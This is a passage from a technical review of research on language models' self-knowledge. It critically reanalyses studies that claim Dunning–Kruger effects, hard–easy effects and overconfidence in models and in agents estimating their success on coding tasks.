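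Later work on behaviour has not settled the matter. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each on 23,944 such examples about itself and the same number about the other. On well over a thousand new examples for each target model, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did.

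Both forecasters could read the prompt and the response, so they shared much of the useful evidence. The outcome was also a change in how often a behaviour occurred over many long responses, which a model can hardly simulate in one step. Both features distinguish this task from Binder and colleagues' short answers, but they don't explain why Belinda Li and colleagues found a self-advantage in 2026 with the same two models, on the narrower question of whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues note this conflict and suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or that a model may first have to learn how it generally behaves before it can learn to use any private signal. Their tasks were more varied, so that first stage would take more data. Training on several times as many examples would test the second explanation.

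Two other studies report self-advantages. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped an outside predictor more than explanations from models of other families, including stronger models. Some of this may come from a model's access to its own reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. Neither result is about forecasting correct answers, so both are compatible with Xiao and colleagues' findings.

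### Interpreting a null result

A comparison may find no self-advantage because almost nothing in the results being predicted is specific to one model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) estimated how much was model-specific for nine kinds of behaviour and performance in 12 models, by comparing each model's results with the average of the other models' and allowing for measurement noise. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in success rates by subject was specific to the model, compared with about 97% for some tests of how agents follow policies.

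When a model saw the exact questions, its forecasts of its own success rates by subject had an average correlation of 0.43 with its actual results. The correlation was about the same, 0.40, for forecasts about "capable AI agents in general". It was higher for the average of other models' forecasts about themselves (0.62), and highest for other models' actual results (0.83). Only 4% of the variation was left to explain, so we can't tell much from these figures about whether models could detect their own peculiarities.

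The null result is more informative where models differ a great deal. On one of the agent tests, a model's forecasts of its own behaviour correlated at 0.11 with what it did, while other models' forecasts about themselves correlated at 0.24 with that model's behaviour. Even here, the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, so they may have failed at forecasting events rather than at knowing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether a model's forecasts added any predictive information to the other models' actual results. Across all the tests they added a little (partial correlation 0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), though careful reading of the questions could have produced this without self-knowledge. This kind of test avoids the bias of selecting disputed questions because it uses all the questions.

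A model can also assess itself well without having an advantage over outsiders. If A and B both forecast A's successes with an AUROC of 0.90, A's forecasts are good, even though they are no better than B's. A model without an advantage may still have private information, but training may not have taught the model to use it, or the question may have been too coarse to elicit it.

### When a difficulty forecast is enough

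A forecast based only on difficulty can still be very useful for deciding which questions to hand to a person. Suppose model A in the opening example answers only the 50 questions with the highest forecasts. These are the 40 easy ones, which it gets right, and ten disputed ones, of which it gets five right on average, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. With complete self-knowledge, its accuracy would be 100%.

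The forecast is the same for A and B, so it doesn't help the user choose between them. Whichever model the user picks will get 50 of the 100 questions right. If each model's forecast reflected its own strengths, the user could send the chemistry questions to A and the music questions to B and get 60 right. Routing between models of similar ability therefore depends on self-knowledge, for which the evidence is weakest, unless the user has a record of each model's past results.

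Such records can also improve difficulty forecasts. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. When shown the answer, it then forecast its own successes with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 after training on its own record alone. The combined training used about eight times as much data, which is easy to justify in practice because one forecaster then serves all eight models. With at most 5% of its given answers allowed to be wrong, Llama3-70B could answer 30.0% more of the questions using this forecaster than using its own untrained confidence.

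Even without training, other models' replies can help predict whether a model will succeed. Moran and Whiting took a typical model for each benchmark, asked it 20 times whether it could solve each item, and compared its share of yes replies with the average reply of all 20 models. The average predicted the model's success better in six of seven cases. For GPT-4o on MathBench, the AUROC was 0.742 for the average and 0.630 for its own replies.

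Difficulty forecasts need checking whenever the questions change. Xiao and colleagues' forecaster, trained on the exam, ranked answers to trivia questions as well as a forecaster trained on trivia did, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained one. Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031. A forecaster of this kind is also likely to fail for a model with unusual strengths, such as a small model trained intensively in chemistry, until the forecaster is given that model's own results.

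## Checking reports of a Dunning–Kruger effect in language models

### Confident mistakes

In an early report, *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023), Singh, Devkota and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2, on 40 questions. The questions covered common misconceptions, mathematics and the kind of reasoning tested for law school admission. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10 before and after answering. GPT-4 rated its confidence above 7 on every question and got 25 right. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rated its confidence above 7 on 28 questions before answering and got only 5 of them right.

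Singh and colleagues compared such confident mistakes to the Dunning–Kruger effect but claimed only a parallel, because establishing a firm link would require statistical analysis and more variables. They were right to be cautious. The Dunning–Kruger pattern requires weak performers to overestimate themselves more than strong ones. Confident mistakes show only that a model is sometimes overconfident, and GPT-4 had the most right answers of the nine models. The ratings also can't show how much any model overestimated itself, because a rating of 9 out of 10 isn't a probability of 90%. They also likened the models' higher confidence on the easiest questions to a beginner's overestimation, but a model with perfect self-knowledge would also be more confident on easy questions.

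The data even suggest that Claude 2 was good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Of the 18 answers it rated above 7 after answering, 14 were right, and all 14 that it rated below 5 were wrong. Some of this probably reflects differences between subjects, since its ratings were extremely low on the law school questions.

### Programming languages as subjects

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), a Microsoft Research study, makes the stronger claim that less capable models overestimate themselves more, and that models overestimate themselves more in rare programming languages such as COBOL and Ceylon. The study tested six models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, with between 90 and 1,000 questions per language. Each model rated its confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate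 task, it chose which of two questions it was more confident of answering.

The study defines overconfidence in a language as mean confidence minus accuracy, then compares this with the same accuracy figure. Because there are so many questions, chance variation in accuracy has little effect on the slope. If accuracy varied between languages with a standard deviation of 10 points around 70%, chance would add only about −0.05. But this comparison can show only that confidence follows accuracy too weakly, not that a model is worse at spotting its mistakes in the languages it knows least.

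The pairwise choices raise a different problem. The researchers treated each choice as a match between two questions and computed ratings with Elo, the system used for chess players, and TrueSkill, a similar system. They then rescaled the ratings so that the lowest-rated question got 0 and the highest got 1. The results look like probabilities, but they only show where each question falls between the lowest-rated and highest-rated ones. Suppose three questions have ratings of 900, 1,000 and 1,100, which become 0, 0.5 and 1. If the set also includes a question rated 1,500, the first three become 0, 0.17 and 0.33, although the model's order of preference among them is the same.

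The rescaling can also create a Dunning–Kruger pattern across models. In standard Elo, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at its starting value however confident the model is. (The rule printed in the paper subtracts a different amount from the loser, probably by mistake.) If the ratings spread evenly around that average, every model's mean relative confidence is 0.5 after rescaling. A model with 30% accuracy then seems overconfident by 20 percentage points and one with 90% accuracy seems underconfident by 40, even if both know exactly which questions they will get right. The paper reports that the relative confidence curve crosses the accuracy curve and suggests that stronger models may be underconfident, but the rescaling alone would produce this crossing.

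### A correlation with the wrong sign

In its tables, the paper defines overestimation as stated confidence minus relative confidence, rather than confidence minus accuracy. Across languages, this gap has a rank correlation of 0.775 with accuracy. If the gap measured overestimation, the positive correlation would mean that models overestimate themselves more in their best languages, the opposite of the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The paper acknowledges this in one passage and concludes that stated confidence becomes unreliable as performance rises, but elsewhere it treats the same correlation as a measure of the effect's strength.

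The gap doesn't measure error, because its calculation doesn't use accuracy. In this hypothetical example, model A's stated confidence is perfect and model B's is always 90%, but their relative confidence still averages 50 in every language.

| Language | Accuracy of both models | A: stated confidence | A: stated minus relative | B: stated confidence | B: stated minus relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
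| Rare | 40% | 40 | −10 | 90 | +40 |
| Middling | 60% | 60 | +10 | 90 | +40 |
| Popular | 80% | 80 | +30 | 90 | +40 |

Model A's gap correlates perfectly with accuracy, so by the study's measure it has the strongest possible Dunning–Kruger effect. Model B overestimates itself by 50 points in the rare language and by 10 in the popular one, but its gap never changes. The positive correlation in the study means only that stated confidence rises faster with accuracy than relative confidence does.

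This changes how we should read the study's other results. Training models on a single programming language raised the correlation from 0.775 to 0.921, which the paper presents as a stronger Dunning–Kruger effect. It could equally mean that the trained models' stated confidence tracked their accuracy more closely. The paper also draws conclusions about overconfidence in rare languages by correlating a language's popularity rank with the models' confidence, but that correlation leaves out accuracy.

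Some of the figures also need checking. Under each of the three methods of calculation, the correlation across languages and its p-value are identical to those across models. A p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ fits a rank correlation of 0.775 among 37 languages, but the same correlation among six models would not be significant. The same three correlations also appear as the baseline for the training experiment, which used a different dataset with eight languages.

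To get more than six participants, the researchers also gave models different personas, sampled repeated answers at a higher temperature, and wrote ten paraphrases of the prompt, counting each version as a participant. Repeated samples from one model all have the same ability, so any differences in their scores are due to chance. Under the study's original definition of overconfidence, r would be zero and the slope would be −1, however well the model knew its own ability. Such versions can help estimate how much one model's answers and confidence vary, but they can't replace a range of weak and strong performers.

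### What the code data could still show

The researchers released their questions and the models' predictions, so a reanalysis could cost much less than the original study. The stated confidences are the best place to start. For each model, a researcher could split the questions in each language in half, estimate how much confidence rises per point of accuracy, and report average confidence separately. Even Ceylon would have 45 questions in each half. A slope for confidence against accuracy well below 1 would show that a model's confidence in rare languages doesn't fall as far as its accuracy.

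With about 29,000 questions per model, the researcher could also measure how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers within each language (AUROC). This would test the metacognitive-deficit account more directly, as long as the comparison accounts for the way skill itself raises AUROC. Six models would still be too few to establish a general relation between skill and self-knowledge.

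The pairwise choices don't need ratings or rescaling. The researcher could take the pairs in which the model got one question right and the other wrong, and count how often it preferred the one it got right. Guessing would give 50%. The researcher should count pairs from the same language separately from pairs that mix languages, because a model can do well on mixed pairs just by preferring Python to Ceylon. Another model's choices would control for general difficulty.

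*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* leaves open whether the pattern it reports has a purely statistical cause. As a better experiment, it proposes training models in different ways and checking whether their performance and their ability to judge performance improve together.

### Declining to answer is not underestimation

Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) reported another Dunning–Kruger effect in *Scaling Truth*, which tested nine models on 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that professional fact-checkers had rated true or false. Smaller models gave definite verdicts more often and were less accurate. Llama 2 7B gave a verdict on up to 88% of claims, and about 60% of its verdicts were right. GPT-4o reached 89% accuracy on the claims it judged, but it sometimes judged fewer than 40% of all claims.

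Qazi and colleagues drew a Dunning–Kruger chart using the share of claims that received a definite verdict as "perceived ability" and the accuracy of those verdicts as "actual ability". But the share of claims a model judges isn't its prediction of how many it will get right. Suppose a model knew the truth about 40% of the claims, gave correct verdicts on exactly those, and declined to judge the rest. Its self-knowledge would be perfect, but the chart would show it underestimating itself by 60 points.

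Declining to answer also raises the accuracy of the remaining verdicts. Suppose a model is confident about 50 of 100 claims, and would judge 45 of those and 25 of the others correctly. If it judges all 100, its perceived ability is 100% and its actual ability is 70%. If it judges only the 50 it is confident about, its perceived ability is 50% and its actual ability is 90%. The same model can therefore appear less accurate and overconfident, or more accurate and underconfident, depending on how often it declines to answer.

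Qazi and colleagues partly dealt with this by also measuring ability with claims that every model had judged and with scores on a general knowledge exam. The pattern remained, which supports their finding that the stronger models in this group held back more. But the models that held back most came from OpenAI, while the smaller models came from Meta and Mistral, so the cause may be how each company trains its models to answer. The study also counted "probably false" as no verdict, which penalizes a model for expressing moderate confidence. One of the strongest models, o1-preview, gave a verdict on 72% of claims with 84% accuracy, though the researchers tested it with only one of the four prompts.

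The practical warning doesn't depend on the chart. If Llama 2 7B judges 88% of claims and gets 40% of those verdicts wrong, it misinforms the user on about a third of all claims. A small organization that can't afford a better model has reason to worry about these errors whether or not the model is overconfident.

### A model that scores worse than guessing

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, asked four models 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks and had them give a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer. They found that the least accurate model, Kimi K2, was the most overconfident. The table adds the largest standard deviation possible for ratings on this scale, given their mean.

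| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Reported standard deviation of confidence | Largest possible | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5 | 18.6 | 16.1 | 7.1 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0 | 10.6 | 41.0 | 34.7 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9 | 27.0 | 6.8 | 14.3 | 0.175 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7 | 72.4 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 0.104 |

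The claim depends almost entirely on Kimi K2. Among the other three models, the one with middling accuracy is the least overconfident. Kimi K2's score is also implausible. It got 6.6% right on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most sensible of four endings to a passage. Guessing would give 25%, and with 1,500 questions chance can't explain the shortfall. The scoring program may have misread the format of the answers, or many replies may have broken off before the answer. If so, Kimi K2's real accuracy was higher and its overconfidence lower. The 72-point gap can't count as evidence about its self-knowledge until someone has read a sample of its replies.

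The confidence figures also have problems. Ratings from 0 to 100 with mean m can have a standard deviation of at most the square root of m(100 − m), which occurs when every rating is 0 or 100. The standard deviations reported for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceed this limit, so either some recorded ratings were off the scale or the table is wrong. Ghosh and Panday take Haiku's large standard deviation as a sign that it adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question, but its averages on the individual benchmarks suggest otherwise. Its mean confidence was 74.0 on HellaSwag, where it got 82.9% right, and 88.2 on the trivia benchmark, where it got 45.9% right.

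Even if we accept the data, they don't support the metacognitive-deficit account. Confidence was more closely related to correctness in Kimi K2, the least accurate model, than in Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate. All four correlations are weak, and they pool four benchmarks of different difficulty, so they don't show that less accurate models judge their own competence better either.

### The hard–easy effect

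Hard questions can make a model appear to have poor self-knowledge, through the same hard–easy effect seen in people. Juslin and colleagues trace the effect's prominence to a 1977 study using two-option questions, in which people were overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when it occurs. Across a series of tests, overconfidence falls as accuracy rises if and only if

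(correlation of mean confidence with accuracy) × (standard deviation of mean confidence) < (standard deviation of accuracy)

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the effect must appear whenever mean confidence varies less than accuracy. This is true both of people who rate their confidence at random and of people whose confidence in each answer equals their chance of being right. Merkle concludes that you can't tell good judges from bad ones by whether the effect appears.

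Language models show the effect clearly. In a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The averages for each set, calculated from the paper's results for individual models, vary much more:

| Question set | Task | Mean accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
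|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a passage | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |

Accuracy varies more than mean confidence across the six sets, with standard deviations of about 19 and 12 points, so by Merkle's condition a hard–easy effect was inevitable. HaluEval is weak evidence about a model's own competence, because the researchers supplied the answers and made about half of them false.

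Michael and colleagues call the finding novel for AI, but *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work by Wen and colleagues that found it in larger models. It also describes a study in which Sun and colleagues found that confidence fell more slowly than accuracy and called this an "inverted Dunning-Kruger pattern". So researchers have given opposite names to much the same relation between confidence and accuracy.

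### How difficulty passes for incompetence

A researcher who had only the logic puzzles would find a textbook Dunning–Kruger pattern between models. The reading questions give a different picture.

| Model | Accuracy on logic puzzles | Overconfidence | Accuracy on reading questions | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 29.1% | +38.3 | 88.4% | −20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | +55.1 | 83.8% | +1.7 |
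| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.9% | +29.0 | 94.8% | −21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | +49.5 | 93.1% | −13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4% | +51.2 | 91.9% | −6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.9% | +39.1 | 97.7% | −13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | +26.1 | 98.8% | −16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.3% | +4.4 | 94.2% | −7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.5% | +1.0 | 98.8% | −10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | +1.5 | 98.8% | −6.1 |
| o3 | 96.5% | −15.0 | 97.7% | −22.1 |

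On the logic puzzles, the seven weak models overestimate themselves by 26 to 55 points and the four strong ones by at most 4. On the reading questions, six of the same seven underestimate themselves. Claude Haiku 3 underestimates itself by 21 points, and the more accurate Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 6. The seven models therefore don't have a general tendency to overestimate themselves. Their confidence mostly didn't fall as far as their accuracy when the questions got harder. The four strong models might have done the same on puzzles that were equally hard for them, but this test couldn't show that because they got nearly everything right.

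The difference in skill may also be smaller than it appears on these puzzles. The prompt limited written reasoning to 100 words, which matters less to a model that can reason at length before it replies. And the comparison covers only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues dropped any puzzle for which at least one model's reply was unusable.

A fairer comparison would give each model questions on which it gets about the same share right, say 60%, and then compare the models' overconfidence. The existing results allow only a rough version of this. Llama 3.1 8B got 83.8% of the reading questions right and was overconfident by 2 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 84.9% of the true-or-false questions right and was overconfident by 14. This shows that a stronger model can be more overconfident than a weaker one at similar accuracy, though the difference in question format may account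 for some of the gap.

The LifeEval questions come closer to holding skill constant. The prompt describes, for example, a 25-year-old American man, and the model outputs a predicted age at death and a probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the actual probability from official US life tables, so luck doesn't affect the score. When the prediction had to be within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

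Ten of the 11 models had nearly the same mean score, between 53.0% and 54.5% against a maximum of 56.8%, but they differed widely in how well their confidence followed difficulty. For each model, the researchers estimated how many points overconfidence rises when the best achievable probability falls by one point. Because the models' guesses were close to the best possible, this is roughly 1 − b, where b is again the rise in self-assessment per point of ability. The estimate was 1.00 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence barely responded to difficulty, 0.60 for GPT-4o, 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1. Models that guess lifespans equally well can therefore differ greatly in how well they judge whether a guess is likely to be right.

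The models marketed for reasoning did better, averaging 0.17 against 0.73 for the others. Some of them apparently remembered the life tables. An AI judge found strong evidence of this in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one of 751 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, so memory doesn't explain the whole advantage. The advantage may not carry over to other tasks, since *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident.

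### A checklist for new claims

1. Do the self-assessment and the score measure the same thing on the same scale? Qazi and colleagues compared how often models answered with how often their answers were right, and the code study compared rescaled rankings with accuracy.
2. Does the reported statistic include accuracy, and does it have the sign that the claim predicts? The code study's main correlation fails on both counts.
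3. Would a model that gives the same confidence everywhere produce the same chart? If so, the chart isn't evidence that weak performers are worse at spotting their mistakes. This applies to the code study's plots of confidence and accuracy.
4. Is the low score real? Kimi K2 scored far below chance on a multiple-choice test.
5. Are the summary figures possible? Two of the standard deviations that Ghosh and Panday report are too large for the scale.
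6. How many independent models are there? Personas, paraphrases and repeated samples of one model don't add any.
7. Does the pattern survive on an easier test? The weak models that Michael and colleagues tested were very overconfident on logic puzzles, but most were underconfident on reading questions.
8. Did anyone test whether the weaker models are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, beyond what their lower skill entails? None of the studies that reported a Dunning–Kruger effect here did.

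## Predicting success before and during long tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Measuring its self-knowledge differs from measuring a model's on exam questions, because an attempt can take hours and cost money, and a failed attempt can do damage. The agent also learns about its chances of success as it works, for example when a test fails or a file is missing, so its first estimate soon goes out of date. Its estimates have to be good enough to decide whether it should start, carry on or stop.

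### When an attempt is worth making

Suppose that success earns an amount G, failure costs an amount L, and declining the task earns and costs nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability p, an attempt is worth on average

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

With a one-dollar reward and a one-dollar penalty, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If failure costs three dollars, the threshold rises to 75%. Overconfidence changes the decision only when the estimate is above the threshold and the true chance is below it. An agent that estimates 80% when its true chance is 60% is right to accept the first offer, but it also accepts the second, on which it loses 60 cents on average.

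An agent deciding whether to continue a task should consider only the costs still to come. Suppose success is worth $10, the work costs $4, and failure has no other cost. The agent should start if its chance of success exceeds 40%. Once it has spent $3, finishing costs only another $1, so it should continue if its chance exceeds 10%. To decide well partway through, the agent must therefore estimate the remaining cost as well as its chance of success.

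### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on estimates of this kind. In the first, the test on 1,140 Python tasks, every model overestimated its success, even though the prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. As general capability rose, only the Claude models got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, and most of them were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

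In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers in a row, each for one Python task, with a reward of $1 for correct code and a penalty of $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result, which stayed in the conversation. The prompt told models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

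Half the contracts were solvable. There are 512 possible orders of nine solvable and unsolvable contracts, and the experiment used each order once, so even after a run of failures the next contract was solvable half of the time. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and neither does accepting at random. The average profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

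which reaches 50 cents for a model that knows exactly what it can do.

A model can raise its profit without getting better at telling the two kinds of contract apart. In this hypothetical example, a model gives only two different estimates.

| Model's estimate | Solvable contracts | Unsolvable contracts | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 70% | 40 | 80 | 33% |

Both estimates exceed 50%, so the model accepts all 200 contracts and earns nothing. If it accepts only those it rates at 90%, it gains $60 and loses $20, for a net gain of $40, or 20 cents per contract offered. Its AUROC is 0.70 in both cases. It could also accept only those contracts by correcting the 90% estimate to 75% and the other to 33%, then applying the 50% threshold.

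Most of the improvement in the experiment was of this kind. Claude Sonnet 3.5 discriminated no better on the ninth contract than on the first, and its average estimate fell only somewhat. But by the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, though their AUROC rose only slightly. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions and still earned roughly nothing. Several smaller models got worse at discriminating. Every model's average estimate was still above 50% on the ninth contract.

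The reason the models started declining contracts is less clear. *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, an earlier abstract of the study, attributed the change to increased risk aversion, which would mean the models required a higher chance of success than before. According to the full paper, the models were risk averse throughout, so a modest drop in their estimated chances of success pushed many contracts below an already high threshold. Comparing each model's threshold on the first and ninth contracts would help decide between the two explanations, but the paper's appendix groups contracts by accumulated profit instead.

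For each level of profit, Barkan and colleagues found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these thresholds reproduced nearly all of every model's decisions. They then worked out how much value each model placed on money. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally good, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u(w) is the value of having earned w dollars in total. If a model that has earned nothing so far accepts only above 75%, then losing a dollar must count three times as much as gaining one. All the models came out as risk averse by this measure, and the paper concludes that their decisions were approximately rational given their overly high estimates.

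This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. One of the two tests checked whether u rises with profit, but the equation guarantees this for any thresholds between 0 and 100%. A high threshold also doesn't necessarily reflect risk aversion. A model could be following the prompt's request for caution or correcting for stated percentages that are too high. The decisions do follow the stated estimates closely, but the required format may have encouraged this, because the model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision.

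### Estimates after every tool call

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects. Each of ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and after submitting its work it gave a final estimate. The prompt stated that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task. Four configurations used hidden reasoning, but a model can't finish a task this long in its hidden reasoning before giving the first estimate.

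All the Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. The final estimates discriminated significantly better than the first ones for only four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off). Models with reasoning did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

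The Sonnet models' discrimination first rose and then fell below where it had started. At first, their confidence grew faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, which opened a gap between the two. But their confidence on the failed tasks kept rising, and the gap closed again. Several of the models regained much of the lost discrimination when prompted to reflect on their finished work.

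When a model submitted early, the analysis carried its last estimate forward to the later steps. Otherwise, the results for step 60 would have covered only tasks that took 60 calls, which are probably harder than average, and a change in the mix of tasks could have looked like a change in self-knowledge.

### Which of these results could be artifacts

Only the first experiment's trend in overconfidence relates error to something close to the score. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models by an average of four benchmarks, including the one that supplied the 1,140 tasks. With that many tasks, luck moves a success rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. But if every Claude model had given the same estimates, overconfidence would still have fallen as success rates rose, so the fall alone isn't evidence of better self-knowledge. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, although skill itself can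 raise AUROC. If the Llama and GPT models' success rates rose with general capability while their overconfidence showed no trend, their estimates must have risen about as much, which is the opposite of what a Dunning–Kruger pattern requires.

Regression to the mean can't explain the growing overconfidence in the third experiment. A model's actual success rate is the same at every step, so any change in its overconfidence is a change in its average estimate.

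The contracts avoid the artifact in another way, by giving every model the same success rate, so that differences in overconfidence between models reflect only their estimates. But the solvable contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved, and the unsolvable ones from 193 that every model had failed. (GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out later and got slightly adjusted sets.) This leaves out the other 676 tasks, on which the models' results differed. A forecaster that knew only which tasks are hard for everyone could therefore score perfectly, and the experiment can't detect knowledge that is specific to one model.

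The 50% success rate on the contracts also differs from each model's usual rate. Suppose a strong model solves 60% of all the tasks and a weak one solves 30%, and each gives its own average as its estimate for every contract. Both estimates are correct on average for the full set of tasks, but on the contracts the strong model looks overconfident by 10 points and the weak one underconfident by 20. Holding the success rate constant can therefore make the stronger model look more overconfident, so the experiment is better suited to showing how each model changes over the nine contracts than to ranking models by overconfidence.

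### Newer agents on harder tasks

Studies from 2026 have repeated parts of this work with newer models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. A separate agent, built on the same model as the agent doing the work, estimated the chance of success three times: after reading the project but before any attempt, after seeing the finished code, and after being told to look for bugs in that code.

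| Model | Actual success | Overconfidence before | AUROC | Overconfidence after | AUROC | Overconfidence after bug hunt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | 0.62 | +39 | 0.58 | +26 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | 0.53 | +55 | 0.51 | +40 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | 0.64 | +34 | 0.55 | +20 | 0.64 |

The agents were still overconfident. Seeing the finished code didn't help them tell good work from bad, and all three AUROCs were slightly lower than before the attempt. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the AUROC of GPT-5.2-Codex's first estimate runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

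The models became less confident as they worked, unlike the Sonnet models in the earlier study. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, the average estimate dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which ended up underconfident. These drops were mostly uninformative, because confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. When a Claude agent saw only the finished code, its average estimate went back up to 61%. These swings suggest that the level of confidence depends heavily on what the agent is shown and asked. For instance, Kaddour and colleagues told the assessing agent to consider signs of confusion, which may explain the difference from Barkan and colleagues' results as much as the newer models do.

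*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a large open model, on two sets of command-line tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success five times per task before starting and then made up to 32 attempts, so luck in a single run hardly affects the success rates. The average estimates below are the reported success rates plus the reported overconfidence.

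| Model | Success, easier set | Average estimate | Success, harder set | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The weakest model overestimates its success rate the most, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern. On the easier set, though, the three models' estimates differ by only 9 points and their success rates by 31, so most of the difference in overconfidence comes from the success rates. Each model's estimates also track difficulty well. On the harder set, its average estimate fell by roughly 80 to 90% as much as its success rate. The models seem able to distinguish the harder set from the easier one, but the small ones greatly overestimate their success rates on both.

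Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on command-line tasks, so comparing the two comes close to the training test needed to check Kruger and Dunning's account. On the easier and harder task sets, overconfidence was 16 and 17 points lower after training. Most of that drop came from higher success rates (13 and 10 points), and the rest came from lower estimates (3 and 7 points). The drop in estimates is in the direction the account predicts, but the training may also have changed how the model states confidence, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

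Suvarna and colleagues also report that GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score of the three models on the easier set, 0.21. It would have scored 0.20 by giving its success rate, 73%, as the estimate for every task. By this measure, even the best of the three models gained nothing from varying its estimates between tasks.

### Halfway through a task

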